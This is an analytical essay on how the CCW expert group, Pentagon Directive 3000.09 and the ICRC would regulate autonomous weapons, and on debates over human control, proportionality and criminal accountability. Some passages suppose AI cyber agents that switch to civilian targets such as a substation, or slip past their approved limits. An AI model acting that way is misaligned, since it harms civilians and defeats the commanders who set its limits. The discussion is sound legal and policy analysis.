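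The statement by the chair, In den Bosch, settled part of this. A weapon counts if people give it a category of targets and it determines which members to attack. The chair contrasted this with a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation picked out by the people planning the attack. A United Nations transcript of the debate shows that Nigeria was among the states that supported adding the word "specific". The contrast implies that a weapon sent against a specific group may fall outside the description, much as it would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. But this exception depends on what people did before the launch, whereas "capable of" applies regardless of how they use the weapon. The two tests can give different results for a homing missile, and future negotiators will probably have to choose between them.

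Under the December 2025 draft, the reference to loss of life covers any weapon that can kill, even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects, and in den Bosch read the final text similarly. A drone that destroys an empty lorry would count if it could also have killed a driver, but malware that can only wreck machinery probably would not.

The report does not define "intervention". Its description covers a weapon that an operator merely watches, because the weapon can go ahead if the operator does nothing. If a weapon must wait for an operator to approve each target, the description does not cover it unless it also has a mode that skips approval. An operator who approves every target after a two-second glance presumably does intervene, so the description does not measure the quality of human control.

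### What human judgment and control would require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, deals with the quality of control in separate paragraphs. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. The phrase is a compromise. It includes the "control" that campaigners want, while "context-appropriate" is close to the "appropriate" that the United States prefers to "meaningful".

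The draft listed measures that states "should" take. A human would assess the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. It would need an off switch that works in time, a mechanism that automatically destroys or disables it, or both.

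Under the draft, a commander who launched several Harpy drones would specify the types of radar to target, the hours of patrol, an area on the map and a maximum number of strikes. The draft gave no figures for any of these, so a twenty-minute patrol and a nine-hour one could both comply. A self-destruct timer alone would satisfy the draft's last measure, though it would not let anyone call off an attack if refugees arrived.

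The draft's bans mostly repeated existing law. One would forbid using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. The draft did not expressly ban targeting people, although one of its "should" measures would restrict use to "military objects", a term that, taken literally, excludes soldiers.

Some of this may not have survived in the final report. A week after its adoption, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. The meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls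 for Negotiations Growing* (2026), likewise thought that the report understated the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. In Türkiye's view, even the word "must" only reflects duties that each state already has, so a government that shares this reading could accept the whole text without changing anything it does.

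### The Pentagon's judgment rule and senior review

The Department of Defense does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify when that judgment must occur.

The directive relies more on procedure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before entering service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials must establish that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must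 stop or get further input from the operator.

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, concludes from this clause that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That rules out a drone that patrols until it finds something. But the limit is whatever the commander intends, and the directive sets no maximum. The 2023 version also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, which is much harder to achieve with an image classifier than with a library of radar signals.

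Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those supervised systems fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive also does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Unguided shells are easy to exclude because they don't select targets. The cyber exclusion is harder to justify, since the Stuxnet worm found its target without an operator and broke machinery.

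In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recalls that the drafters excluded autonomous cyberweapons for a practical reason, not because they thought them unimportant. They expected that it would be hard enough to get a bureaucracy to agree on any policy on autonomy, and that including cyber operations would involve so many more offices that the whole effort might fail. That was a sensible reason to leave them out of a first directive in 2012, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the exclusion now that AI agents can get through a well-defended network by themselves.

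The Pentagon may soon revise the text. According to CSIS, the White House ordered an update on 5 June 2026, due by 3 September, with yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still lists the January 2023 version as the latest. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid change. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

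### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It published its main recommendations in 2021. On 28 August 2026, three days before the expert group's last session, it released a working paper on the critical elements of such a treaty (ICRC, 2026).

One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. The clearest example is a weapon that keeps learning during an attack. Because the ban covers design, regulators could reject some weapons before anyone deploys them. It also covers using a weapon in a city when its effects are predictable only in a desert. "Sufficiently" is vague, so people could disagree about whether the ban covers an image classifier that engineers have tested thoroughly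 but whose individual classifications they cannot explain.

The other ban covers autonomous weapons that target people. These weapons have difficulty recognising surrender, injury and civilian status, and the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a sensor and a program start a process that ends in someone's death. The ban would apply even where no civilians are present. It would outlaw an automatic gun that fired on anyone crossing a fenced border strip at night, however clearly the fence marked the danger. A state that depends on such guns would have to put a soldier at the controls.

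The ICRC proposes that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of an operation so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack. Under its proposal, the weapons should be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person should supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

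The expert group's December draft also gave targets, duration, area and number of engagements as examples of things states should limit. The ICRC would make such limits obligatory and add the condition about civilians. That condition would still let a warship defend itself in open water, but would rule out using the weapons in most cities. The limit on targets would also affect armies unequally, leaving considerable uses against an enemy with tank brigades but perhaps almost none against an armed group that drives pickup trucks.

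### Six weapons under the three texts

The table applies each text to weapons from the earlier cases. The mine is an anti-personnel mine, and the missile locks on after launch.

| Weapon | Expert group's description | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Unclear: it needs no operator, but may not "identify" or "select" | Excluded as a mine | Autonomous; banned because it targets people |
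| Radio-controlled bomb | Outside: a person fires it | Outside: a person fires it | Outside: a person fires it |
| Homing missile | Unclear: it can choose among ships, but people may have picked the group | Semi-autonomous if tactics are meant to confine the search to chosen targets | Outside if it homes in on a chosen target; unclear if it has to search |
| Harpy | Inside | Autonomous; needs senior review | Autonomous; allowed within the limits |
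| Stuxnet | Probably outside: it could break machinery but was not built to kill | Excluded as a cyber capability | Unclear: code may not count as applying "force" |
| AI cyber agent | Unclear: it selects targets, but may be neither a "weapon" nor lethal | Excluded as a cyber capability | Unclear; if covered, probably banned as unpredictable |

The three texts agree only on how to classify the radio-controlled bomb and the Harpy. They exclude the bomb because a person sets it off, and they would probably exclude Israel's exploding pagers for the same reason, although the people who sent the command could not see who was holding each device. All three definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person acts before the weapon strikes, regardless of what that person knows about the target.

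Leaving out mines and planted bombs usually does little harm because other law covers them. Amended Protocol II binds the United States. Members of the Ottawa Convention have already banned the mine in the table, so the ICRC's ban would change nothing for them.

The directive excludes mines as a class, whatever is inside them, which works less well for a mine with advanced software. Sauer's imagined anti-tank mine, with its camera and classifier, would select vehicles at least as actively as a Harpy selects radars, but the directive on its face would not require senior officials to review it. Amended Protocol II would require records and precautions to protect civilians, but it has no rule on testing a classifier.

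No treaty specifically covers homing missiles either. If the expert group's text excludes a homing missile because the crew chose a "specific group of targets", only the general rules on attack apply to it. Those rules are probably enough when a crew fires at an enemy flotilla that is alone at sea. They also apply in a busy strait, but no separate limit on the missile's search area would help to enforce them.

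The widest gap concerns cyberweapons. No weapons treaty regulates malware the way Amended Protocol II regulates mines, and states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack under the general law of war. The CCW is also a treaty on conventional weapons, and the December draft kept a reference to the convention's scope in square brackets, which usually means that delegations had not agreed on it.

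Even if a future treaty covered code, the present wording would fit an AI agent poorly. A general agent might be able to open a dam or cut off a hospital's electricity, so it could meet the description on the chair's reading of "capable of", even though Stuxnet, which looks far more destructive, did not. The December draft's rule against changing mission parameters would not help much, because an agent told to stop an air-defence network could switch its attack from the radars to a civilian substation without changing its goal, which may be the only parameter anyone gave it.

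### The Review Conference of November 2026

The states in the CCW had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva what to do with the expert group's work. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing and asked for one to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China asked for a new mandate that all sides could accept, but did not call for a binding treaty in those statements.

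On 21 November the conference gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, the legal news service Jurist reported. States left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and will return to that question after the drafting. The mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, under which the group could only formulate "elements" of an instrument, but it does not start the treaty negotiations that some states wanted.

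The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate had argued that such weapons could significantly reduce humanitarian harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Both governments accept that IHL applies but deny that it needs a binding supplement, though the American military has imposed an additional review on itself.

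Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count headed *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The count comes from a group that wants a treaty, and a government open to talks may still reject the result. But it is good evidence that resistance to a treaty is far from universal, though under the consensus rule a majority cannot overrule the other states.

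The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC had warned three days earlier, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Afterwards, it said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots objected in particular to the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

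Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could veto it. Governments that found Amended Protocol II too weak did this to produce the Ottawa Convention. It bans anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. Russia has already called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could set stricter limits than the CCW is likely to agree by 2028, but it would probably not bind several of the militaries most able to build the weapons.

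## Who makes the legal decision when software picks the target

Any new treaty is probably years away, so for now the general law of war governs most autonomous weapons. Its duties of precaution fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers disagree about who these people are when software picks the target. Some think programmers and commanders decided everything in advance. Others think the main legal decision now comes during development and testing. Others think all that matters is whether the weapon's selections are lawful, and still others that a person has to reason about the particular attack.

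### Choices that people make in advance

Tim McFarland, a research fellow at the University of Queensland, argues in Liivoja and Väljataga's collection that machines never decide. A computer stores instructions that people have written and carries them out. Many of these have the form "if X happens, do A; otherwise do B". When X is an operator's keystroke, nobody would say that the computer chose A. McFarland thinks the computer doesn't choose A when X is a signal from the surroundings either, though it may seem to because nobody is touching the controls. Whoever wrote the program chose both the action and the condition for it, and the computer cannot decline to run the instruction.

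McFarland gives the example of a hypothetical cyberweapon that carries a description of a type of database where an adversary keeps sensitive information. The weapon scans a network, compares each system it finds with the description, and damages any that match. In McFarland's view, the weapon's developers selected the targets before the program ran.

McFarland regards autonomy as a form of human control that people exercise before an operation instead of during it. They exercise much of this control outside the code. He quotes William Boothby, a retired air force lawyer, on what people would settle before an autonomous aircraft took off: the area and period of the search, the fuel, the weapons, and how closely an object must match before the aircraft attacks it. Stuxnet also took a lot of human work, which Symantec's analysts thought might have occupied five to ten core developers for six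 months.

McFarland made the same case in *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that gives his own views, not the organisation's. He writes that an army using an autonomous weapon has replaced a "live" human decision with a decision process that people specified earlier. But he grants that the human decision may change in character. Operators might still pick individual targets, or they might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on software to apply them to each target.

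That concession matters because the rules on attack concern particular targets. The developers of the database weapon selected a type of database. If a hospital runs the same product with the same settings, the weapon may destroy its records, even though none of the developers had heard of that hospital. The victim depends both on the rule the developers chose and on what is connected to the network.

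McFarland shows that people are behind every response a weapon makes. But this is as true of a pressure mine or NotPetya as of Stuxnet, so it doesn't establish whether those people knew enough to attack lawfully. McFarland doesn't claim that it does, and his post accepts that all the usual legal duties apply and that some operations may need a lot of direct human involvement to meet them.

### Learned rules and open-ended goals

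The argument works best for a program like Stuxnet, whose conditions an engineer could read. With an image classifier, the relevant instruction might be "if the score is at least 0.9, attack". A person wrote that line, but nobody wrote the weights that produce the score. Most of the human-written code is general-purpose arithmetic that could also run weights trained to recognise something else.

McFarland anticipates this objection. He points out that some radars adjust their own settings as background noise changes, to keep the rate of false alarms constant. Their designers chose the rule that produces the settings, though not each setting. He extends this reasoning to software that learns from examples, and even to software that keeps learning in use. In his view, because the developers intended the learning process, the rules it produces carry out the operator's intent, even if nobody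 knows exactly what those rules are.

McFarland's claim is convincing for the radar, because engineers can state the aim precisely and check any setting against it. It is less convincing for a classifier, because people who train a program to recognise tanks don't intend every pattern it picks up. If the program mistakes a muddy combine harvester for a tank, nobody intended that. McFarland makes an exception for malfunctions, but the program ran exactly as its developers wrote it. If such an error counts as a malfunction, his claim covers only cases where the weapon does what people wanted. If it doesn't, he has to say that the operator intended to attack a combine harvester.

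AI agents make it harder to say who made the legal decision. An agent that shuts down a substation to stop an air-defence network has carried out its commander's intent only in a limited sense, because the commander may never have considered the substation.

A reader of the ICRC blog post asked how programmers could control what a machine might later learn. The reply, apparently from McFarland, was that developers would have to limit the range of possible behaviour in advance and verify that it stayed lawful. It left open whether they would have to foresee every change or only keep the weapon within acceptable limits, and whether each new behaviour would need its own legal review. This is sensible, but it makes the case for human control depend on limits and testing as well as on the fact that people wrote the code.

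### Moving the decision into development

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, concentrates on that earlier work in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016). He considers weapons whose artificial intelligence could reproduce human reasoning, though he thought such weapons might never exist. He compares them with soldiers, whom he also calls autonomous weapon systems. No commander can be certain what a soldier will do, but training, orders and discipline give good grounds for confidence, and commanders keep shaping their soldiers after the soldiers join a unit. Commanders would have almost no such influence over a weapon's software, so using the weapon would be like sending a recruit into battle straight from basic training.

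Corn therefore thinks that efforts to ensure legal compliance should focus on development and procurement. The armed forces would define the weapon's task and purpose, such as finding and suppressing enemy air defences, so that lawyers knew what to assess. The state would set a standard of legal compliance that every weapon had to meet before entering service. Corn wants this standard to be higher than the one for a new soldier, partly because the commander in the field cannot correct the software later. He also argues that experts can find and fix faults in software, whereas a soldier's dangerous flaws may stay hidden until the soldier acts on them.

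The claim about finding faults has become less convincing, because tests show only part of how classifiers and AI agents will behave in unfamiliar surroundings. Thorough testing is therefore more important, but it gives the people who rely on it less confidence than Corn expected.

One of Corn's own comparisons also shows that part of the decision has to stay with the user. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends American warships against missiles, is no better than a mine at telling civilians from combatants. Far fewer people object to it, because something flying low and very fast towards a warship is almost always a missile. Users can rely on the gun mainly because of where they use it. A procurement official can restrict it to open water, but only the ship's officers can find out whether a civilian aircraft is nearby at a given time.

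### Whether lawful selections are enough

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who has advised American commanders in several wars, thinks the search for the right amount of human control is a mistake. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that weapons should instead be judged by whether they can select and attack targets in a way that complies with the law. He reads Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis but not requiring a person to do it. If a machine could do the analysis better, he would want the machine to do it. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly said that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be "an end in itself".

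Jensen draws on a scenario by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A targeting team that includes a lawyer approves a target and passes it to an F-16 pilot. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing and the aircraft's computers and releases the bomb without checking anything independently. Such attacks are common, and the pilot's ignorance doesn't make them unlawful. Jensen concludes that responsibility is spread along a chain of people, including commanders at several levels and those who develop and approve the weapon. When governments negotiated the words "plan or decide", Switzerland and others worried that the wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors.

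The scenario is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target. But it doesn't show that nobody has to judge the target, because the targeting team had already examined it. No team has examined a lorry that nobody knew about until a drone found it.

Hitting the right targets is also not the same as taking precautions. A gunner who shells a street without looking and happens to hit only soldiers has still not done everything feasible to verify the target. Jensen could answer that relying on a well-tested system is a form of verification. That answer may be good enough for a weapon that attacks military radars in an empty area.

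Jensen's argument is harder to accept for proportionality. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, while the law uses imprecise terms, possibly on purpose. To train or test such a system, someone would need a large collection of past attacks with agreed answers about which caused excessive harm, and nobody has one. Jensen accepts that a state may not field a weapon that selects and engages targets unless the rule of proportionality can be met, and he doesn't predict when the technology will be good enough. His position therefore permits less in practice than his dismissal of human control might suggest.

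### A person's reasoning about an attack

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), Harvard Law School researchers Dustin Lewis and Hannah Sweeney defend nearly the opposite view, that only people can perform a state's duties under IHL and that they have to use their minds to do so. A person exercises what they call cognitive agency by acting with awareness of the duty, intending in good faith to fulfil it, and making sure each mental task it involves is done to a sufficient standard.

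Applying the proportionality rule includes finding out about civilians and civilian objects in the area, assessing the military advantage, and considering whether the information is good enough. Someone also has to estimate the likely harm, judge how much would be excessive, compare the two, and refrain from attacking if the harm is too great.

Lewis and Sweeney write that a program might give a fuller and more accurate picture of where civilians are, and they suggest that people arguably ought to use one in some situations. But a person who merely "rubber stamps" a program's output has not performed the duty. Lewis and Sweeney leave it to governments to say which of the tasks a machine may carry out.

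An officer who sends a Harpy over a closely watched stretch of desert for twenty minutes could complete all these tasks before launch. If the same officer sent it over a whole province for nine hours, they could not estimate the harm from striking a radar whose position was still unknown. Even if the Harpy recognised every radar correctly, nobody would have compared the harm from each strike with the advantage. Listing the tasks shows exactly which ones nobody has done, which is more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop".

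The legal basis for the theory is partly inference. Lewis and Sweeney concede that "cognitive agency" is not an established legal term. Only people could do this reasoning when states wrote the treaties, so the drafters may have assumed that people would do it without meaning to require this permanently. Lewis and Sweeney reply that states have not changed the assumption, and that they found no government claiming that a machine can perform the state's legal duties. In 2024, ten states including the United States and the United Kingdom told the CCW's expert group that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Their statement is strong evidence of who has the duties, but gives little indication of how much people must think about each target.

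### Control that varies with the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They think that at any level, people must be able to catch the machine's mistakes, must remain legally answerable for its attacks, and must ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about human life. They distinguish five ways to divide the work between people and the machine.

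| The person's part | The program's part | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select | By default |
| Chooses from a list of targets | Suggests targets | By default |
| Approves each target | Selects targets | For targets planned beforehand, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Watches and can cancel | Selects and attacks | Only for defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
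| Sets the mission | Selects and attacks | Only within very tight limits on area and time |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, learning and swarming as reasons for more human control, because these features make a weapon harder to predict. On that basis, an operator would normally have to choose each of the Harpy's targets. States would have to agree internationally on any exception. The weapon would lose much of its military value, since an enemy could stop it by jamming its link to the operator.

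The scheme explains why many people accept the Phalanx but worry about a drone searching a city, which a uniform rule cannot easily do. Its weakness is political, because states in the CCW have taken more than a decade to agree on a mandate to draft something and are unlikely to agree soon on a list of exceptions. Formally requiring more human involvement may also achieve little if operators trust the machine too readily. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this tendency is worst when the operator can only cancel a choice the machine has already made.

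### Whether machines would follow the rules better

In *Out of the Loop*, Gary Brown (2016) doubts that having a person make the decision improves matters at all. He points out that fear and anger lead soldiers to break the rules, and that some then lie about it. A machine has no life to protect, so at a checkpoint it could shoot out the tyres of an approaching car and risk being blown up, whereas a frightened guard might shoot the driver. This is a good argument for moving the guard out of danger, but a soldier who operated the gun remotely would be just as safe and could still make the choice.

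Brown also thinks that machines may cope better than people with complicated situations, and he cites two air crashes. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a seawall in San Francisco because the pilot didn't realise that the chosen autopilot mode left the throttle to him. Three people died. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Brown writes that the pilots had disengaged an autopilot that might have saved them, but the French investigators found that it had disconnected itself after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew then reacted badly, so the crash is evidence of both human error under pressure and automation that stopped working when its sensors failed.

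Brown suggests that the law of war may be reaching the same stage as automated flight, where machines still need supervision but have become so complicated that people are less and less able to help. This is plausible for rules whose inputs software can check. An exhausted officer might forget that a listed hospital stands 300 metres from the target, but software can check the list every time. It is hard to show that a machine is better at judging whether ten civilian deaths would be excessive, because two competent commanders may disagree about the answer, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should land safely.

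Machines also make mistakes that people would not. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. A machine could make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still attack something that any soldier would have spared. For now, Brown's argument is a stronger case for using software to block doubtful attacks than for letting it authorise attacks.

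### One strike, one patrol or one operation

The results of these arguments depend on whether an attack is a single strike or a whole patrol. Suppose a commander sends twelve loitering weapons to search a district for radars for six hours. If the patrol is one attack, the commander makes a single assessment at launch, and the software's selections are details of how the weapons carry out the attack. If each strike is an attack, as the ICRC believes, the commander needs an assessment that holds for up to twelve strikes on radars that nobody has found yet. McFarland's policy-like decision looks adequate for a single attack but somewhat insufficient for twelve.

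The choice can also change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose ten of the weapons each find a radar. Nine of the radars stand in open fields, where strikes would harm no civilians. The tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would be expected to kill twenty civilians. Across the patrol, that averages two deaths per radar, which a commander might defend. But the tenth strike on its own would be expected to kill twenty civilians to destroy one radar, which is much more likely to be excessive.

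The law gives some support to both approaches. When they joined Additional Protocol I, several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. But Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A commander who draws a box around a town and sends drones to hit whatever matches a profile comes fairly close to this, because one decision replaces several. However, the drones should spare whatever lies between the targets, which a bombardment would also hit.

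Counting each strike separately does not always protect civilians better. An agent might disable thirty pumping stations one after another, each supplying a barracks and a few hundred homes. Each step could seem proportionate even though together they left a city without water. A careful planner would have to consider the combined effect as well as each step.

Cyber operations are even harder to divide up. An agent may pass through 49 computers without damaging them and then destroy the equipment connected to the fiftieth. If only the destruction counts as an attack, the detailed rules on precautions apply only to the last machine. A commander who approves the operation as a whole may not know which machine that will be.

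It seems reasonable to group strikes together only when the same facts support the legal judgment about each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of missiles fired together at a line of enemy tanks that a person has already identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, but the person has judged every tank they could hit. The search of a district would fail this test, because the commander can infer little about one radar from what is known about another.

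### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, which includes switching on a weapon. Lewis and Sweeney see a possible gap if nobody could trace a machine's behaviour to a person acting for the state. Such a gap seems unlikely as long as a soldier or official launches the weapon. An injured state doesn't generally have to prove that any individual meant to do wrong, but it must show a breach. If the attackers took every feasible precaution and the weapon then failed, there may have been no breach.

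Criminal guilt is personal and harder to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove both intent and knowledge. It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. Knowledge includes awareness that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

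A commander who reads that 84% of a classifier's matches on a busy road will be civilian vehicles, and uses the weapon there anyway, could hardly deny knowing that it would hit civilians. A commander who never looked at the figures may only have been careless, which is not usually enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a somewhat wider view in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, and accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard could cover a commander who suspected that the software was unsafe and used it regardless.

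A programmer who deliberately wrote code to attack ambulances could be guilty as an accomplice, but one who mislabelled photographs two years before a war almost certainly lacked the necessary intent. Brown asks why the people responsible for programming errors, or for faulty rules of engagement, should not be liable. He thinks manufacturers could be as liable as makers of defective bombs, who he says in a footnote are "not very liable".

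People can also be held to account without criminal punishment. Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and changes to procedure. These don't require proof of criminal intent, so they are probably the most realistic response to ordinary mistakes.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard stops commanders from benefiting from ignorance. The US Supreme Court gave an early and disputed version of the doctrine in the 1946 case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita.

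Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, two international lawyers at the University of Sheffield, devote a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection to command responsibility for autonomous cyberweapons. The doctrine fits such weapons poorly because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a program cannot have a guilty mind in law or be punished by a commander. A commander can still take steps to prevent harm by limiting the program's access, reading its logs and disconnecting it. A court could therefore treat the program as something like a subordinate, but judges are wary of extending criminal liability by analogy. The doctrine still covers the people involved, so if an operator deliberately directs a program at a hospital, the operator's commander may be guilty too.

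Corn would extend the doctrine to what he calls "procurement responsibility". An official who approved a weapon would be criminally responsible if it broke the law because its review had been objectively inadequate. He concedes that present law does not go this far, because procurement officials rarely command anyone who fights. His proposal would give them a strong reason to insist on proper tests, but it could also make them liable for other people's choices. A commander who sent an agent approved for one military network into a civilian power grid would be the right person to prosecute, but if the agent reached the grid because the review had missed an obvious way around its limits, the official would be a better candidate.
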